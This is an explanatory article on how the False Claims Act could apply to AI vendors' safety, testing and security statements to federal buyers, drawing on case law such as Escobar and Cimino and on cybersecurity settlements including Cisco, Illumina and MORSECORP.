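# False Claims Act liability for AI vendors' safety and security certifications

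## How the False Claims Act works

The False Claims Act (FCA) is a general federal law that penalises knowingly false claims for United States government money. It does not mention artificial intelligence (AI) or safety. For AI vendors, the question is whether the government can treat a vendor's statement that it tested, secured and monitored its AI as an enforceable condition of payment. A violator owes three times what the government lost (treble damages), plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person who knows about the deception can sue in the government's name and keep part of the money recovered. K&L Gates' *The Expanding False Claims Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, puts recoveries in fiscal year 2025 at $6.8 billion, the highest annual total so far. Many states have similar acts protecting their own funds.

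Congress passed the Act in 1863, after investigations into Civil War contractors who had billed the government for worthless or nonexistent goods. Much of its present force comes from the 1986 amendments, which raised damages from double to triple and the penalty from $2,000 to between $5,000 and $10,000. Inflation adjustments have since increased the penalty further. The amendments also defined the state of mind that a plaintiff must prove and improved the rewards for private suits. In its report on the bill, the U.S. Senate (1986) cited rising fraud, noting that the Defense Department had conducted 2,311 fraud investigations in 1984, 30 percent more than in 1982.

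### What a plaintiff has to prove

Section 3729 of title 31 of the U.S. Code (2020) applies to anyone who "knowingly presents, or causes to be presented, a false or fraudulent claim for ...", or who knowingly makes or uses a false record or statement material to such a claim. A plaintiff must therefore show a claim, a falsehood, a guilty state of mind, and some connection between the falsehood and the payment.

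A claim is any request or demand for money or property, under a contract or otherwise, presented to a federal officer, employee or agent. The term also covers a request to a contractor or grantee if the money is for the government's purposes and the government supplies or reimburses any part of it. An AI vendor's monthly invoice to an agency is therefore a claim, and an invoice to a contractor who passes the cost on to the agency may well be one too. The vendor's published safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it will apply, is not a claim. Even if the framework is misleading, it matters in an FCA case only as a statement that helped to get a claim paid.

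A false claim can be as simple as a bill for something the seller never delivered. In AI cases, the agency will usually have received a working model, and the dispute will be over what the vendor said or failed to say about it.

To prove scienter, the legal term for the required state of mind, a plaintiff must show that the defendant actually knew the information was false, or acted in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it was true. The plaintiff need not show a specific intent to defraud. The Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023) that scienter depends on what the defendant itself believed when it asked for the money, so an honest mistake is not a violation even if it costs the government a great deal.

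The falsehood must also be material, meaning it has a natural tendency to influence payment or is capable of influencing it. Courts apply this definition strictly, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), although a literal reading would cover fairly trivial falsehoods.

### Three routes to a false claim

Suppose an agency buys an AI assistant under a contract that requires the vendor to test its model every quarter by trying to make it leak data or ignore its safeguards, and to fix any problems it finds. If the vendor skips the spring test, that alone does not make its claims for payment false. Whether a claim is false depends on what the vendor tells the government, and when.

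If the vendor signs a form stating that it ran the test and then bills for the quarter, it has made an express certification, which is a written or spoken statement that it has met a requirement. This is the easiest kind of falsehood to prove because the false statement is on paper. K&L Gates observes that the Justice Department increasingly examines what contractors certify as well as what they bill. The firm says that proposals, questionnaires and compliance reports can all create liability. The Department's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative has pursued contractors over statements of this kind since 2021.

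Even if the vendor signs no certification, its invoice can be a false claim. Under the theory of implied certification, a request for payment can be false because it misleads by leaving out a known breach. The courts of appeals used to disagree about this. The Seventh Circuit required an affirmative falsehood. Other courts accepted omissions, though some did so only where the government had expressly labelled the breached requirement a condition of payment. In *Escobar*, the Supreme Court accepted the theory and did not require the label. The case concerned a Massachusetts clinic that billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor and disabled people, for therapy by staff who lacked the required licences.

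The Court held that implied certification applies at least where two conditions are met. The request for payment must make specific representations about the goods or services, and the failure to disclose the breach must make those representations misleading half-truths. The clinic's bills carried codes for particular kinds of therapy and identification numbers for particular job titles, so anyone reading them would have assumed that the staff had the qualifications for those jobs. The Court compared the clinic to a job applicant whose résumé lists earlier jobs and then a retirement, when the retirement was a prison term for bank fraud.

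It left open whether an invoice that requests payment without describing what was provided implicitly represents that the sender is entitled to the money. The wording of an AI vendor's invoices may therefore matter a good deal. An invoice for "AI assistant, 400 seats, April" represents little more than that 400 people had access. One that charges separately for "security maintenance" could lead the agency to assume that the vendor did all the security work the contract describes, including the test it skipped.

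Fraudulent inducement means winning a contract by making a false statement. It can make every later invoice under that contract count as false, even if the invoice itself is accurate. If the vendor in the example had told the agency while bidding that its model had already passed such a test, when it had not, all its invoices could count as false, including those for quarters in which it tested as promised.

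The fraudulent inducement doctrine goes back to a 1943 Supreme Court decision about electrical contractors who rigged their bids for public works. The D.C. Circuit applied it to software in *United States ex rel. Cimino v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2021). Paul Cimino, a former IBM sales representative, alleged that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had lost interest in renewing a licence for software it only partly used, and that IBM arranged an audit hoping to show that the agency had exceeded its licences. By Cimino's account, the audit initially found $500,000 in penalties. IBM allegedly kept that figure from the agency, worked with the auditor to produce much larger ones, and told a senior official that the IRS owed $91 million, which IBM would waive in return for a new agreement. The agency signed for $265 million over five years. The court had to take these allegations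 as true at that stage, and it let the inducement claim proceed.

It also held that a plaintiff must show but-for causation, meaning that the agency would not have signed the contract without the lie. Materiality is a separate and less demanding requirement, since a statement can be capable of influencing an agency that would have signed anyway. Plaintiffs in AI cases may have trouble proving causation if the agency chose a model for its price and never opened the vendor's safety report.

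Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Applies But-For Causation Standard, Weak Materiality Test to FCA Claims*, a law firm's commentary, notes that a concurring opinion in the case questioned whether fraudulent inducement is a viable theory under the Act. Judge Rao wrote both the concurrence and the opinion for the court. The court's opinion lends the doubt some support, because it acknowledges that the fraudulent inducement rule rests on a common-law gloss and that the text of the Act prohibits only false or fraudulent claims. But Supreme Court precedent supports the rule, and it remains the law.

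### Hidden debts and other people's claims

A "reverse" false claim is one that avoids paying money to the government, rather than obtaining money from it. The U.S. Code covers anyone who uses a false record to escape an obligation to pay the government, or who knowingly conceals or improperly avoids such an obligation. An obligation is an established duty, whether or not the amount is fixed, and it can arise from a contract, a regulation, or keeping an overpayment. An AI vendor could fall under this provision if its contract entitled the agency to a refund after a security failure and the vendor hid the failure. A duty to report incidents would probably not be enough by itself, because the provision concerns obligations to pay or transmit money or property, and an incident report is neither in the ordinary meaning of those words.

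The Act also covers anyone who causes someone else to present a false claim. This matters for AI developers because they may sell to agencies through a reseller or cloud company that holds the contract and sends the invoices. The closest precedent is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Bornstein* (1976). Model Engineering had a $2.1 million contract to supply the government with radio kits, and it bought the electron tubes for them from United National Labs. United sent tubes that were below the required quality but falsely marked as meeting it. Model built 397 of these tubes into its kits and billed the government in 35 invoices.

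United was liable even though it never billed the government, because it shipped the tubes knowing that Model would put them into the kits and bill the government for them. The Court counted three penalties, one for each of United's separately invoiced shipments, rather than 35, reasoning that the Act penalises a person for his own acts and not for someone else's.

A developer that gives a cloud company a false test report for use in a federal bid is in much the same position as United was with its markings. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026), another law firm's briefing, warns that developers without government contracts face exposure if they know that their products are subject to government requirements and the use of those products results in false claims. It is uncertain how far courts will accept this view, and the federal actions O'Melveny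 cites over exaggerated claims about AI products all relied on other laws. A developer that does not know its model is going to an agency also lacks the knowledge that United had.

### A qui tam suit from filing to payment

The Justice Department can sue on its own initiative, but many cases begin with a private person, the relator, who is usually a current or former employee of the defendant. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit, from a Latin phrase that the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013) translates roughly as one who prosecutes for himself as well as for the King. Defendants have repeatedly challenged these suits as unconstitutional. The relator need not have suffered any harm, because the suit is over an injury to the government.

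The relator, who must have a lawyer, files the complaint in federal court under seal, so that neither the public nor the defendant sees it, and gives the Justice Department substantially all of his or her evidence. Under 31 U.S.C. § 3730, the complaint stays sealed for at least 60 days, and the Department generally asks the court for longer. The Department's undated memorandum *False Claims Act Cases* describes extensions of six months at a time and reports that, in the district where it was written, most cases ending in intervention or settlement stay sealed for two years or more.

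Meanwhile, the Department investigates, usually with a law enforcement body such as the inspector general of the agency that paid. It can subpoena documents, interview witnesses, compel testimony and consult experts. A vendor could be under investigation for its statements about testing long before it sees the complaint, although the Department usually makes some effort to tell a defendant about the potential claims before deciding how to proceed.

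The government decides whether to take over the suit, which the Act calls intervention. According to the memorandum, it does so in under a quarter of qui tam suits, though the penalty amounts quoted there suggest the figure is old. If the government intervenes, it has primary responsibility for the case and the relator remains a party. If it declines, the relator can continue alone, and the court may still let the government intervene later for good cause.

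The government can also end the case against the relator's wishes. It may settle if the court, after a hearing, finds the terms fair, adequate and reasonable. It may have the suit dismissed once the relator has had notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The Department's stated reasons for valuing the dismissal power include avoiding adverse precedent (Congressional Research Service, 2023), which could well matter in a first case about AI testing.

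Once the court lifts the seal, the suit proceeds much like other civil litigation. The defendant answers or moves to dismiss, and if the case survives, the two sides exchange evidence and then settle or go to trial. A successful relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the government intervened, depending on how much the relator contributed, and 25 to 30 percent if it did not. The defendant also pays the relator's reasonable legal fees. If the government intervened but the suit rests primarily on information from news reports or official proceedings that the relator did not supply, the share is at most 10 percent. A court can also reduce the share of a relator who planned the fraud, and a relator convicted of taking part in it gets nothing.

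Cimino's suit shows how slowly a case can move. He filed it in June 2013, about six months after the IRS signed. The government investigated for four years and declined to intervene. A district court then dismissed the complaint. In July 2021, eight years after filing and with no trial yet, the D.C. Circuit revived the inducement claim and sent it back. His other claim, that IBM had billed for licences it never provided, failed because he had not pleaded it in enough detail. The government filed a brief supporting his appeal even though it had declined the case, so a refusal to intervene is a poor guide to what the Department thinks of a claim.

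### Fraud and breach of contract

A vendor that fails to do what it promised has breached its contract and owes ordinary contract remedies. It owes treble damages under the False Claims Act only if it also knowingly deceived the government about something material. The Supreme Court said in *Escobar* that the Act is not a vehicle for punishing "garden-variety breaches of contract". Most disputes over AI safety statements will probably depend on whether the vendor committed this kind of deception or only breached its contract.

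If the vendor that skipped its spring test tells the agency before it bills, it has breached the contract but deceived nobody. If it instead ran the test competently and missed a flaw that an attacker later found, it may not even be in breach. If it promised the testing in good faith and ran short of staff a year later, the promise was not a lie, although invoices it then sends without disclosing the missed tests may still mislead the agency. By contrast, a vendor that never meant to test misstated its intentions to win the contract.

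The distinction between neglecting a duty and misleading the government about it also determines who can sue. Relators can bring only FCA claims, according to the Department of Justice memorandum; claims under the common law and other statutes belong to the government. If an engineer learns that her employer has neglected its testing duties but has not misled the government about them, she can report the neglect to the agency but cannot bring a qui tam suit.

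The Justice Department says it draws the same distinction in its cybersecurity cases. Early in 2026, according to Data Protection Report, Deputy Assistant Attorney General Brenna Jenny explained that the Department was targeting companies whose practices did not match their claims of compliance, not trying to punish the victims of data breaches. If prosecutors apply that approach to AI, a vendor that lied about its safeguards could be liable even if no data leaked, and a leak caused by an attacker tricking the model will not by itself be evidence of fraud.

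Fina and Suzor, in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, expect AI to make honest error harder to distinguish from fraud. They argue that even a model's makers often cannot explain its outputs, so a contractor could reasonably maintain that it knew nothing of a bias that emerged on its own. That is a fair defence of a statement about how a model behaves, but a much weaker defence of a statement about what the company did. The model's opacity has no bearing on whether engineers ran the spring test or what they wrote down afterwards.

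## The cybersecurity cases since 2019

The closest precedents for a case against an AI vendor come from cybersecurity. Since 2019 the government has used the False Claims Act to recover money from contractors that allegedly told it, or let it assume, that their systems were more secure than they were. Most of these cases concern the contractors' own networks, which held government information. A few, including those against Cisco and Illumina, concern products the government bought that had security flaws. An AI vendor could face either kind of case, because it may keep an agency's data on its own servers and sells the agency a model that attackers can try to manipulate.

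### The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative

whistleblower.law's *Uptick in FCA Settlements Underscores that Cybersecurity Compliance is a DOJ Priority*, a post by a firm that represents whistleblowers, counts only two cybersecurity cases under the Act that became public before the Justice Department made such cases a priority. The defendants were Cisco and the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne. The Department launched the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative on 6 October 2021. In its announcement, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Announces New Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative*, Monaco complained that companies had "chosen silence" for too long.

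The Department said it would pursue companies that knowingly provide deficient cybersecurity products or services, misrepresent their security practices, or violate duties to monitor and report incidents (McLean, 2026, *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms 'Significant Upward Trajectory'*). Sara McLean led the Department's civil cyber-fraud work before she joined the law firm Akin in November 2025. The best-known settlements since the Department's announcement concern deficient products and misrepresented practices. None of those described below mainly concerns a failure to report an incident, so they offer little evidence of how the government would argue such a case against an AI vendor.

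The first settlement under the Initiative was small. In March 2022, a medical services contractor paid $930,000. It had told the State Department and the Air Force that it would use a secure electronic system for patients' records in Iraq and Afghanistan. The contractor allegedly failed to do so and exposed sensitive records to non-clinical staff, according to the summary in *United States of America ex rel. Erica A. Lenore v. Illumina, Inc* (2023), the whistleblower's complaint in a later case.

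In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the Department recovered more than $52 million in nine cybersecurity settlements, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026). Cybersecurity recoveries had more than tripled in each of the past two years, but they were still less than 1 percent of the $6.8 billion that the government recovered under the whole Act.

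Mayer Brown and McLean both count fifteen settlements from the launch to early 2026, while the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) counts sixteen, worth over $80 million in total. The counts probably differ because some settlements cover other complaints as well as cybersecurity.

The present administration has dropped the name of the Initiative it inherited, as Mayer Brown notes, but it has kept bringing the cases. More than half of the fifteen settlements date from its time in office. Sidley links the largest of the 2026 settlements, with the aerospace company ILC Dover, to the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud, which the administration created that year. McLean describes cyber-fraud cases as now an ordinary part of the Department's work under the Act. An AI vendor therefore can't assume that only one party will pursue this kind of enforcement.

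The table covers two product cases, Cisco and Illumina, followed by seven cases about contractors' own networks.

| Defendant | Settled | Amount | What it allegedly misstated or left out | Who started the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | July 2019 | $8.6 million | Said its surveillance software met federal security standards | Whistleblower |
| Illumina | July 2025 | $9.8 million | Said its DNA-sequencing software followed recognised security standards | Whistleblower |
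| Health Net | February 2025 | $11.2 million | Certified that it met the security terms of a military health contract | Government |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Reported a security score of 104 when the real one was -142 | Whistleblower |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Billed for work on a system without the required controls | Whistleblower |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 | Reported a score of 98 for an environment that did not exist | Whistleblowers |
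| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | Billed the Navy without having the required controls | Government |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2.04 million | Billed while one of its networks lacked the required controls | Whistleblower |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | Billed without required cloud safeguards and security plans | Whistleblower |

### Contractors' own networks

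Most of the network cases involve Special Publication 800-171, a set of safeguards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for sensitive government information on contractors' systems. Defence contracts make the safeguards binding. Contractors have generally assessed their own compliance and reported a score, on a scale from -203 to 110, to the Defense Department.

This arrangement can make a false statement unusually easy to prove. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104, which is close to perfect. Its actual score was -142. According to *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples*, an article by the legal-technology vendor HaystackID, an outside consultant told the company its real score in July 2022. MORSECORP corrected its entry in June 2023, three months after it received a federal subpoena. If that is right,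 the government had a false score, a document showing when the company learned the true one, and eleven months in which the company did not correct it. An AI vendor that reported a benchmark score to an agency and then withheld a much worse retest would leave similar evidence.

The Georgia Tech case also involved a score, but a more disputable one. The university's research corporation reported a score of 98 for contract work for the Air Force and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. The government alleged that the score described a fictitious "virtual" environment rather than a system anyone used for the work. It also alleged that nobody at the university enforced the security rules in its defence contracts. According to HaystackID, a university laboratory researching cyber defence ran desktops and servers without antivirus software.

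The Georgia Tech case is the only cybersecurity case in which the Justice Department has taken over a whistleblower's suit and filed its own full complaint, which it did in August 2024, according to Hogan Lovells. Georgia Tech moved to dismiss, arguing that the government had not adequately alleged that any claim was false or material to payment. The two sides settled for $875,000 in 2025 before the court ruled on the motion, so contractors did not learn from this case whether a misleading self-assessment is enough for a case to survive a motion to dismiss.

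The dispute matters for AI because vendors often test a model in one setting and sell it in another. A test result can be accurate for the laboratory version but reveal very little about the version the agency uses, which may have different safeguards and access to different data. In its complaint against Georgia Tech, the government treated a similar mismatch as fraud, although the case for fraud is much stronger when the test environment is invented than when it is unrepresentative.

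Health Net Federal Services, which administered health benefits for military families under the TRICARE programme, expressly certified that it complied with its contract's cybersecurity requirements. The government alleged that these certifications were false between 2015 and 2018. Health Net allegedly failed to scan for known vulnerabilities on time and ignored warnings from outside auditors and its own audit department. Health Net and its parent company paid $11.2 million to settle the case. Health Net denied the allegations and said it had lost no data. The alleged warnings would have helped the government prove scienter, because they would have made it hard for Health Net to claim that it didn't know about the problems.

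In the remaining network cases, the contractor allegedly sent bills while knowing that it was out of compliance, and the public accounts describe no false score or certificate. Raytheon, for example, allegedly used an internal development system that lacked required safeguards for work on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts between 2015 and 2021. The settlement was announced on 1 May 2025 (A&O Shearman, *Defense Contractors To Pay $8.4 Million To Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, 2025). Nightwing, which had bought the business after the alleged misconduct, was also a party.

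The Honeywell Aerospace case was narrower. In the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026), prosecutors alleged that claims a Honeywell business unit submitted between April 2020 and December 2023 were false because one of its networks did not comply with the NIST safeguards. The company paid $2,042,518.

The case against LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, arose from an inspection by the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees defence contractors. The agency assessed the company's security controls and gave them a score of -170. Prosecutors alleged in the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* that from May 2021 to March 2025, LOGZONE knowingly billed on two Navy contracts without meeting their security requirements. The announcement gives the inspectors' score but does not mention LOGZONE reporting a higher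 one.

The Raytheon and Honeywell settlements appear to rest on implied certification. If so, they go further than the cases about false scores. *Escobar* left open whether simply submitting an invoice implies that the sender is entitled to payment, but the Justice Department has collected settlements on something close to the assumption that it does. An AI vendor that never certified anything could therefore find these settlements more worrying than MORSECORP's, although a company that had contested the issue in court might have won.

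The government has also pursued companies with no prime contract. In December 2025 Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining business, paid $421,234 over inadequate protection for drawings of parts it made for defence contractors. The Department of Justice alleged that the company had caused false claims to be submitted (*Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*). The tube supplier in *Bornstein* was liable on the same basis.

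The Defense Department is phasing out self-scoring for at least some defence work. In November 2025 it began a three-year rollout of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, which requires contractors either to assess their security periodically or to bring in an outside assessor, and to affirm that they comply. Hogan Lovells expects the added certifications to create a clearer path to liability when they are false.

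### ILC Dover and the question of a record

ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, two related aerospace companies in Delaware, agreed on 3 November 2026 to pay $13 million. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports allegations that they billed the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA between 2018 and 2024 knowing they had not met the contracts' cybersecurity requirements. They allegedly stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards, and failed to write and update the required security plan for each system. The manufacturer Ingersoll Rand, which bought ILC Dover in June 2024, said it fixed the problems by that October and settled without admitting liability. The case began with a whistleblower inside the company.

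ILC Dover's $13 million settlement was smaller than at least one other, the almost $15 million settlement in 2025 with Hill ASC, an information technology contractor also known as Hill Associates. Whistleblower Law Collaborative, which represented the whistleblower, still announced the ILC Dover settlement as a record in *ILC Dover Agrees to Pay Record High $13 Million* (2026). Smoak's *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M* (2026) calls it the largest reported settlement in the Department's cybersecurity fraud cases of the past two years. Smoak was writing for another firm that represents whistleblowers, and both firms have an interest in presenting settlements as large.

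Hogan Lovells describes a variety of claims against Hill, including that it billed agencies for specialised cybersecurity services without passing the technical evaluation its General Services Administration contract required. One could reasonably exclude the case, since that allegation concerns Hill's qualifications and not a weak network or product.

The Justice Department, however, seems to have counted the Hill settlement. Seven of the nine settlements in its fiscal 2025 total are easy to identify: the five from that year in the table's network and product groups, plus $1.75 million from the aircraft maintenance company Aero Turbine and $1.25 million from Pennsylvania State University. These add up to about $38 million, so the other two must have brought in more than $14 million between them, and one of them was very likely Hill. By the Department's apparent count, then, ILC Dover's settlement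 is the second largest, though it does seem to be the largest with a contractor accused of neglecting its own security.

### Cisco

Cisco's 2019 settlement was the first payout under the Act for failing to meet cybersecurity standards, according to Reuters (2019). It concerned software that government customers used to manage video surveillance cameras. James Glenn, a security specialist who worked for a Cisco reseller, filed the suit in 2011. The court unsealed it eight years later, when the parties settled.

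Glenn alleged that anyone with access to one camera could potentially break into an agency's entire network. Crowell's *An Opening Salvo for Cybersecurity FCA Cases* (2019), a law firm's alert, says he complained that Cisco failed to tell agencies its software did not comply with the rules. His lawyers also accused Cisco of a misstatement, telling a broadcaster that it had continued to insist the product met the NIST standard while the flaws went unfixed, according to Gizmodo's *Cisco to Pay $8.6 Million in Settlement*. When Cisco released patches in July 2013, it acknowledged that an attacker could gain full administrative control.

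Cisco gave a different account in its public statement. It said that the software's architecture was open by design so that customers could add their own security features, and that it had published a guide in 2009 telling them to pay special attention to doing so. Cisco also said it had found no evidence that anyone had breached a customer's security, and it described part of the payment as, in effect, a partial refund.

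The guide is relevant to AI vendors because they often publish lists of their models' known weaknesses and advise customers to add safeguards. A vendor that has told its customers about a flaw can more easily deny deceiving them. But a vendor that gives only a general warning to take care has not told an agency that the product falls short of a standard the agency requires, and the warning would not excuse a separate statement that the product meets that standard. Because Cisco settled, no court decided how far the guide would have helped its defence.

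Dinsmore's *First False Claims Act Settlement Over Flawed Cybersecurity Could Be a Harbinger* puts the federal share of the settlement at $2.6 million, with about $6 million going to states and the District of Columbia.

### Illumina

Illumina makes DNA sequencing machines that many federal laboratories use. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $9.8 million plus interest, including $4.3 million in restitution, to settle a suit filed in September 2023 by Erica Lenore, a former director at the company who had overseen products already on the market. Lenore received $1.9 million. The case is the best available precedent for an AI vendor because the alleged defect was in the product itself and the alleged falsehood was about how carefully the company had made it.

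In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with Illumina and Lenore, the government contended that Illumina made false claims for payment from February 2016 to September 2023 when it sold ten models of its machines to federal agencies. The machines ran two programs with security vulnerabilities, Local Run Manager, which controls sequencing runs and analyses the data, and Universal Copy Service, which copies the results from the machine to the cloud.

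According to the government, Illumina falsely represented that these programs adhered to cybersecurity standards, including those of NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). This is the only false statement the government alleges, and it is fairly general. The agreement does not identify any standard by number or quote a document in which Illumina made the claim.

The government also contended that Illumina knowingly left security out of the software's design, development, installation and later monitoring, gave too little support to the people and systems responsible for product security, and did not adequately correct design features that had created vulnerabilities. Although none of this conduct was a statement to anybody, the government contended that it helped make the claims for payment false. Presumably, the reasoning is that a company selling such a machine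 implies that it has an adequate programme for finding and fixing security flaws. A prosecutor could make the same argument about an AI vendor that sold an agency a chatbot but assigned almost nobody to find prompts that defeat its safeguards. *Escobar* could be an obstacle, though, and no court considered whether Illumina's sales documents contained the kind of specific representations that mattered in that case.

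Lenore's complaint describes the flaws in much more detail, but its claims are allegations, and she had a personal dispute with Illumina, which she accused of firing her for raising concerns. The main alleged flaw gave ordinary users too much control over the machines. She alleged that after customers complained in 2019 that Local Run Manager kept locking them out, Illumina disabled the safeguard that limited their access, which let every user change settings, turn off firewalls, and alter or delete patients' test results.

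She also alleged that Illumina had written login credentials into its software where users could read them. An internal analysis in February 2020 found a secret key for cloud storage displayed in plain text. Third, she alleged that Illumina dismissed the danger from insiders. In April 2020 its analysts reportedly reasoned that the machines' users were scientists who would not maliciously change the settings. In 2022, three days before Illumina launched a new model, the NovaSeq 6000Dx, an internal report on the machine identified the most likely attacker as a disgruntled current or former employee.

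The allegations about testing most resemble a possible AI case. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, much as a red-team exercise is an authorised attempt to make an AI model misbehave. Lenore alleged that in July 2020 a working group she led discovered that Illumina had never run a penetration test on any of its products. In October 2021 the drug company Roche, a customer, ran one on Local Run Manager and found the excessive user powers. She claimed that Illumina had not run a penetration test on that software, even though it had certified to the government that it conducted cybersecurity testing.

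For the NovaSeq 6000Dx, she alleged that Illumina told the government it performed penetration testing and acknowledged that an automated scan of the source code was not sufficient, but then ran only the scan. If she was right, Illumina made a false statement about a particular test, which is much easier to prove than a false claim to follow good practice in general.

But the government did not adopt that allegation in the settlement. The ten models in the agreement do not include the NovaSeq 6000Dx, and the government's contentions do not mention penetration tests. Press coverage has confused the whistleblower's allegations with the government's. In *Whistleblower who said biotech manufacturer defrauded federal agencies settles lawsuit*, Castro (2025) attributes the account of the missing test on Roche's software to prosecutors, but it comes from Lenore's complaint. The claim that Illumina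 certified tests that never took place is a whistleblower's allegation, for which the government may or may not have had good evidence.

At least one detail in the complaint also looks wrong. Lenore alleged that Illumina first disclosed the Local Run Manager flaw to the government in August 2022, nearly a year after Roche reported it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had already publicised the vulnerabilities in an alert at the start of June (CISA, 2022). Illumina had sent customers an urgent notice on 3 May, according to The Record's *FDA, CISA warn of vulnerabilities in medical devices used for genetic testing*. The delay was therefore about seven months.

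The flaws were serious. The worst in Local Run Manager received 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, and CISA's *Illumina Universal Copy Service* gives a flaw in the second program the same score. An attacker could have taken control of a machine remotely. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in 2022 that neither it nor Illumina had received any report of someone exploiting the Local Run Manager vulnerabilities, but Lenore alleged that ransomware had hit Illumina products at two universities, in 2016 and 2018.

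The government contended that the claims were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred". This fits the Department's stated policy of pursuing misrepresentations, not breaches. The government would still find it harder to persuade a jury that a false statement about safeguards mattered if no breach had occurred.

Lawyers have read the case in different ways. Lenore relied heavily on the FDA's Quality System Regulation, which requires makers of medical devices to validate their designs and correct defects. Skadden's *DOJ Settlement With Medical Technology Company Signals Expanding Cybersecurity FCA Risk* (2025) outlines her argument. Paul Hastings' *At the Crossroads* attributes a similar theory to the government, namely that Illumina falsely certified that it followed the FDA's cybersecurity guidelines. The settlement agreement, however, refers to ISO and NIST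 standards and not to any FDA regulation. If the agreement is the better guide, a false claim to follow a published standard may be enough even for a product that needs no regulator's approval, as is the case for most AI models. If Paul Hastings is right, the precedent is weaker for AI, because the government would have relied on binding rules of a kind that AI vendors mostly do not have.

Illumina denied the allegations. A spokesperson told Castro that the company had settled to avoid the uncertainty, expense and distraction of litigation, and that it had fixed the problems for customers between 2022 and 2024. The agreement protects Illumina from further civil claims for money over the same conduct, but the government can still bring criminal charges, pursue individuals, or suspend the company from federal contracts.

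### Insiders and settlements

Whistleblowers started seven of the nine cases in the table, evidently because people inside a company know things that its government customers do not. An agency that buys a sequencing machine cannot tell how many penetration tests the maker ran, and an official who receives a score of 98 has no particular reason to suspect that the system it describes does not exist. Glenn, who worked for a reseller, was the closest to an outsider among the seven.

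Among the exceptions, the government opened the Health Net case itself, and inspectors caught LOGZONE because the Defense Department has an agency that checks contractors' security controls. Aero Turbine reported its own violations, together with the private equity firm that owned it. The Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* records that both received credit for cooperating. One problem was that an Egyptian software company had gained access to Air Force information, with the involvement of an employee of the private equity firm.

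The cases also cluster where the rules are precise. Nine of the fifteen settlements that McLean counts involved the Defense Department's cybersecurity requirements, which include a numbered list of controls and a scoring system. This must be partly because the Defense Department buys so much, but it is also easier to show that a contractor lacked a listed control than that it lacked "adequate" security. Similarly, it is much harder to prove that an AI vendor broke a promise to test "responsibly" than a promise to run a named test every quarter.

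All nine cases ended in settlements, which prove less than their amounts might suggest. The Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* states that the claims are allegations only and that no one has determined liability. The agreement is neither an admission by Illumina nor a concession by the government that its case was weak. Defendants settle for many reasons, and a university facing years of litigation against the Justice Department may well spend less by paying $875,000 than by going to court and winning.

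MORSECORP is a partial exception because it made admissions as part of its settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. HaystackID reports that the company admitted using unsecured outside email hosting, failing to implement required controls, and lacking consolidated security plans. The admissions make these facts more reliable than those in the other cases, but they do not bind any court in a later case about a different company.

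Judges have therefore had little opportunity to decide whether the Justice Department is right about the law. Hogan Lovells describes the department's cybersecurity theories as largely untested, and notes that the department usually investigates for a long time and then intervenes only to settle. The main exception is the suit against Aerojet Rocketdyne, which produced rulings on materiality before the company settled for $9 million in 2022. A lawyer defending an AI vendor could argue that the settlements in the table have no legal authority.

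Settling a fraud suit does not establish that a company committed fraud, so its insurer may still have to cover part of the settlement. The consulting firm Guidehouse paid $7.6 million to settle a whistleblower's suit, which whistleblower.law counts among the larger cybersecurity recoveries, and its insurer refused to cover the payment. Sidley reports that in September 2026 a federal court in Virginia ordered the insurer to pay all but the $5 million that Guidehouse had to bear itself, and held that the policy's exclusion for dishonest or fraudulent acts did not apply.

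## What AI vendors promise federal buyers

Most of the cybersecurity settlements depended on detailed contract terms, such as the Defense Department's numbered list of controls. AI vendors have so far made few promises that precise to federal buyers. They say a lot about safety, but mostly to the public. A statement creates liability under the False Claims Act only if it has some connection to a claim for payment. Contract terms have the closest connection, because the vendor bills under the contract. Statements in a bid or a security application come next. A safety framework on the vendor's website has the weakest connection, although it may contain most of what the vendor says about dangerous capabilities.

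### The GSA AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts from which other federal agencies can order. Its clause 552.239-7001, the GSA AI clause, is the closest the government has to standard terms for buying AI. It took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its own purchasing regulation before going through formal rulemaking. The clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it a permanent rule, and the officials who manage existing contracts may add it to those contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

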